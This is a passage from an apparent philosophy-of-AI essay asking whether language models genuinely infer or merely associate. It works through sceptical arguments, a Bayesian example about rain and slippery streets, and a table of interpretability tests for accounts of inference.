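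Behaviour is less useful when two mechanisms give the same answers. Millière and Buckner describe the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up every reply in a giant database. Real models can't store every conversation, so new questions can rule out simple lookup, but not necessarily a direct mapping from "Dallas" to "Austin". Friedman and Duede accept that interpretability can help here, though they expect it to be the smaller part of the work.

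### Arguments that models only appear to reason

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that language models use learned associations to produce the appearance of reasoning. A model asked why a car won't start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thick oil, then choose the battery as more likely. A mechanic might say the same, but the model learned from many human explanations, so it could imitate the form of an inference without making one.

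That is a good reason not to judge a process by its output, but it doesn't show that the process is only association. Training rewards a model for predicting words, but Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to conclude from this that the model does nothing else. A network may learn a general procedure because the procedure predicts well. The arithmetic swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, are hard to explain as remembered phrases. Also, much of the evidence that Floridi and colleagues cite comes from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are old models.

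They are more convincing when they say that a model on its own cannot check its explanation against the car. But a person in a locked room can still infer an explanation without being able to check it.

Gottlieb and colleagues similarly conclude that if language models think, they probably only associate. Their argument rests on how people change a model's transitions. They argue that further pretraining and fine-tuning work like conditioning, and that settings such as the randomness of the output don't target particular transitions. Conversation looks more like giving reasons, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Since they locate a model's beliefs in its weights, they argue that nothing a user says can become one of its beliefs and so change its mind.

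Wright's point about suppositions suggests that frozen weights do not rule out inference. If a user writes "Suppose the capital of Texas were Boston", a model could infer an answer about Dallas from that supposition without believing it, just as a person could, and its weights would not need to change. The answer "Boston" would not prove that the model had inferred it, since it might have copied the last city mentioned.

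Some researchers also reject a sharp line between association and inference. *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious reasoning in language. Buckner gives a minimal example of inference in which a lion that usually avoids giraffes has learned to hunt them when they are stuck in sand. If that counts as inferring, some language models probably infer too, but meeting this standard is little evidence that their conclusions follow from their premises.

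### When premises support a conclusion without entailing it

An account of inference also has to cover more than deduction, as *Literal Perceptual Inference* points out. Floridi and colleagues give the example of someone who comes home to a wet lawn and infers that it rained. This inference is invalid as a deduction, because it affirms the consequent, but it may be a very good tentative explanation. The system that inferred rain from a slippery street might therefore reason well, and so might a model that goes from "spins webs" to "spider".

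How strongly a premise supports a conclusion depends on what else is true. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of rain given a slippery street is

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{slippery}) = \frac{P(\text{slippery} \mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{slippery})}$$

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and the street is slippery on 90% of rainy days. In a mild town where the street is slippery on 10% of dry days, seeing a slippery street raises the probability of rain from 20% to 69%. In an icy town where it is slippery on 60% of dry days, the probability rises only to 27%. A system that was equally confident of rain in both towns after seeing a slippery street would be reasoning badly in at least one.

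If the premises only have to support the conclusion, not entail it, the model still needs states with the right content, combined into statements, and a route from the premises to the conclusion. But a single counterexample, such as one icy street, no longer refutes the inference. Researchers would have to measure how often the conclusion is true when the premises are, and whether the model's confidence in the conclusion matches that frequency.

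Inductive inferences make it harder to meet the requirement that a transition respond to its support, because an added premise can ruin a good inductive argument, though it never makes a valid argument invalid. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, therefore includes in the conclusion the claim that no undermining evidence exists. Suppose the model learns that a sprinkler was running, and that the sprinkler always makes the street slippery whether or not it rains. If the sprinkler runs equally often on rainy and dry days, the probability of rain should fall back to 20%. A system that merely associates sprinklers, water and rain might become more confident of rain instead.

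Deductive validity is therefore too strict a test of whether a model infers at all. It is also the wrong standard when the evidence leaves room for doubt, though it still suits arithmetic and other questions whose premises settle the answer. The Dallas question involves both inductive and deductive reasoning. Taking "Dallas" to mean the city in Texas rather than the one in Georgia is a good inductive guess, and the step from there to "Austin" can be deductive.

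### Which accounts an intervention can test

The accounts differ in how much an experiment on a model's internal states could settle:

| Account | Relevant intervention | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inference is causation by beliefs | Change a premise and see if the conclusion changes. | Whether the causal chain is deviant |
| Boghossian's taking condition | Change a state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion. | Whether the model takes them to support it, if taking needs no such state |
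| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's built-in rules | Change the subject matter but keep the structure, then do the reverse. | Whether failures are interference or show that the rule is absent |
| Davies's common factor, as Budding applies it | Change one component and see if all the rule's transitions change, and no others. | Whether the rule is valid, and whether untested cases fit it |
| Friedman and Duede's behaviour-first approach | None at first; vary the context and observe behaviour. | Which of several mechanisms produced the behaviour |
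| Floridi and colleagues' sceptical view | Look for a general rule that works on new content. | Whether inference also requires understanding or contact with the world |

The claim that a model follows a particular rule is easiest to test on Davies's account. The account of built-in rules is also testable if researchers say in advance what would count as interference. The taking condition is testable only if taking corresponds to some state or process that researchers can change. If taking is a basic relation that can't be analyzed further, two researchers could agree on the result of every possible intervention and still disagree about whether the model had inferred anything.
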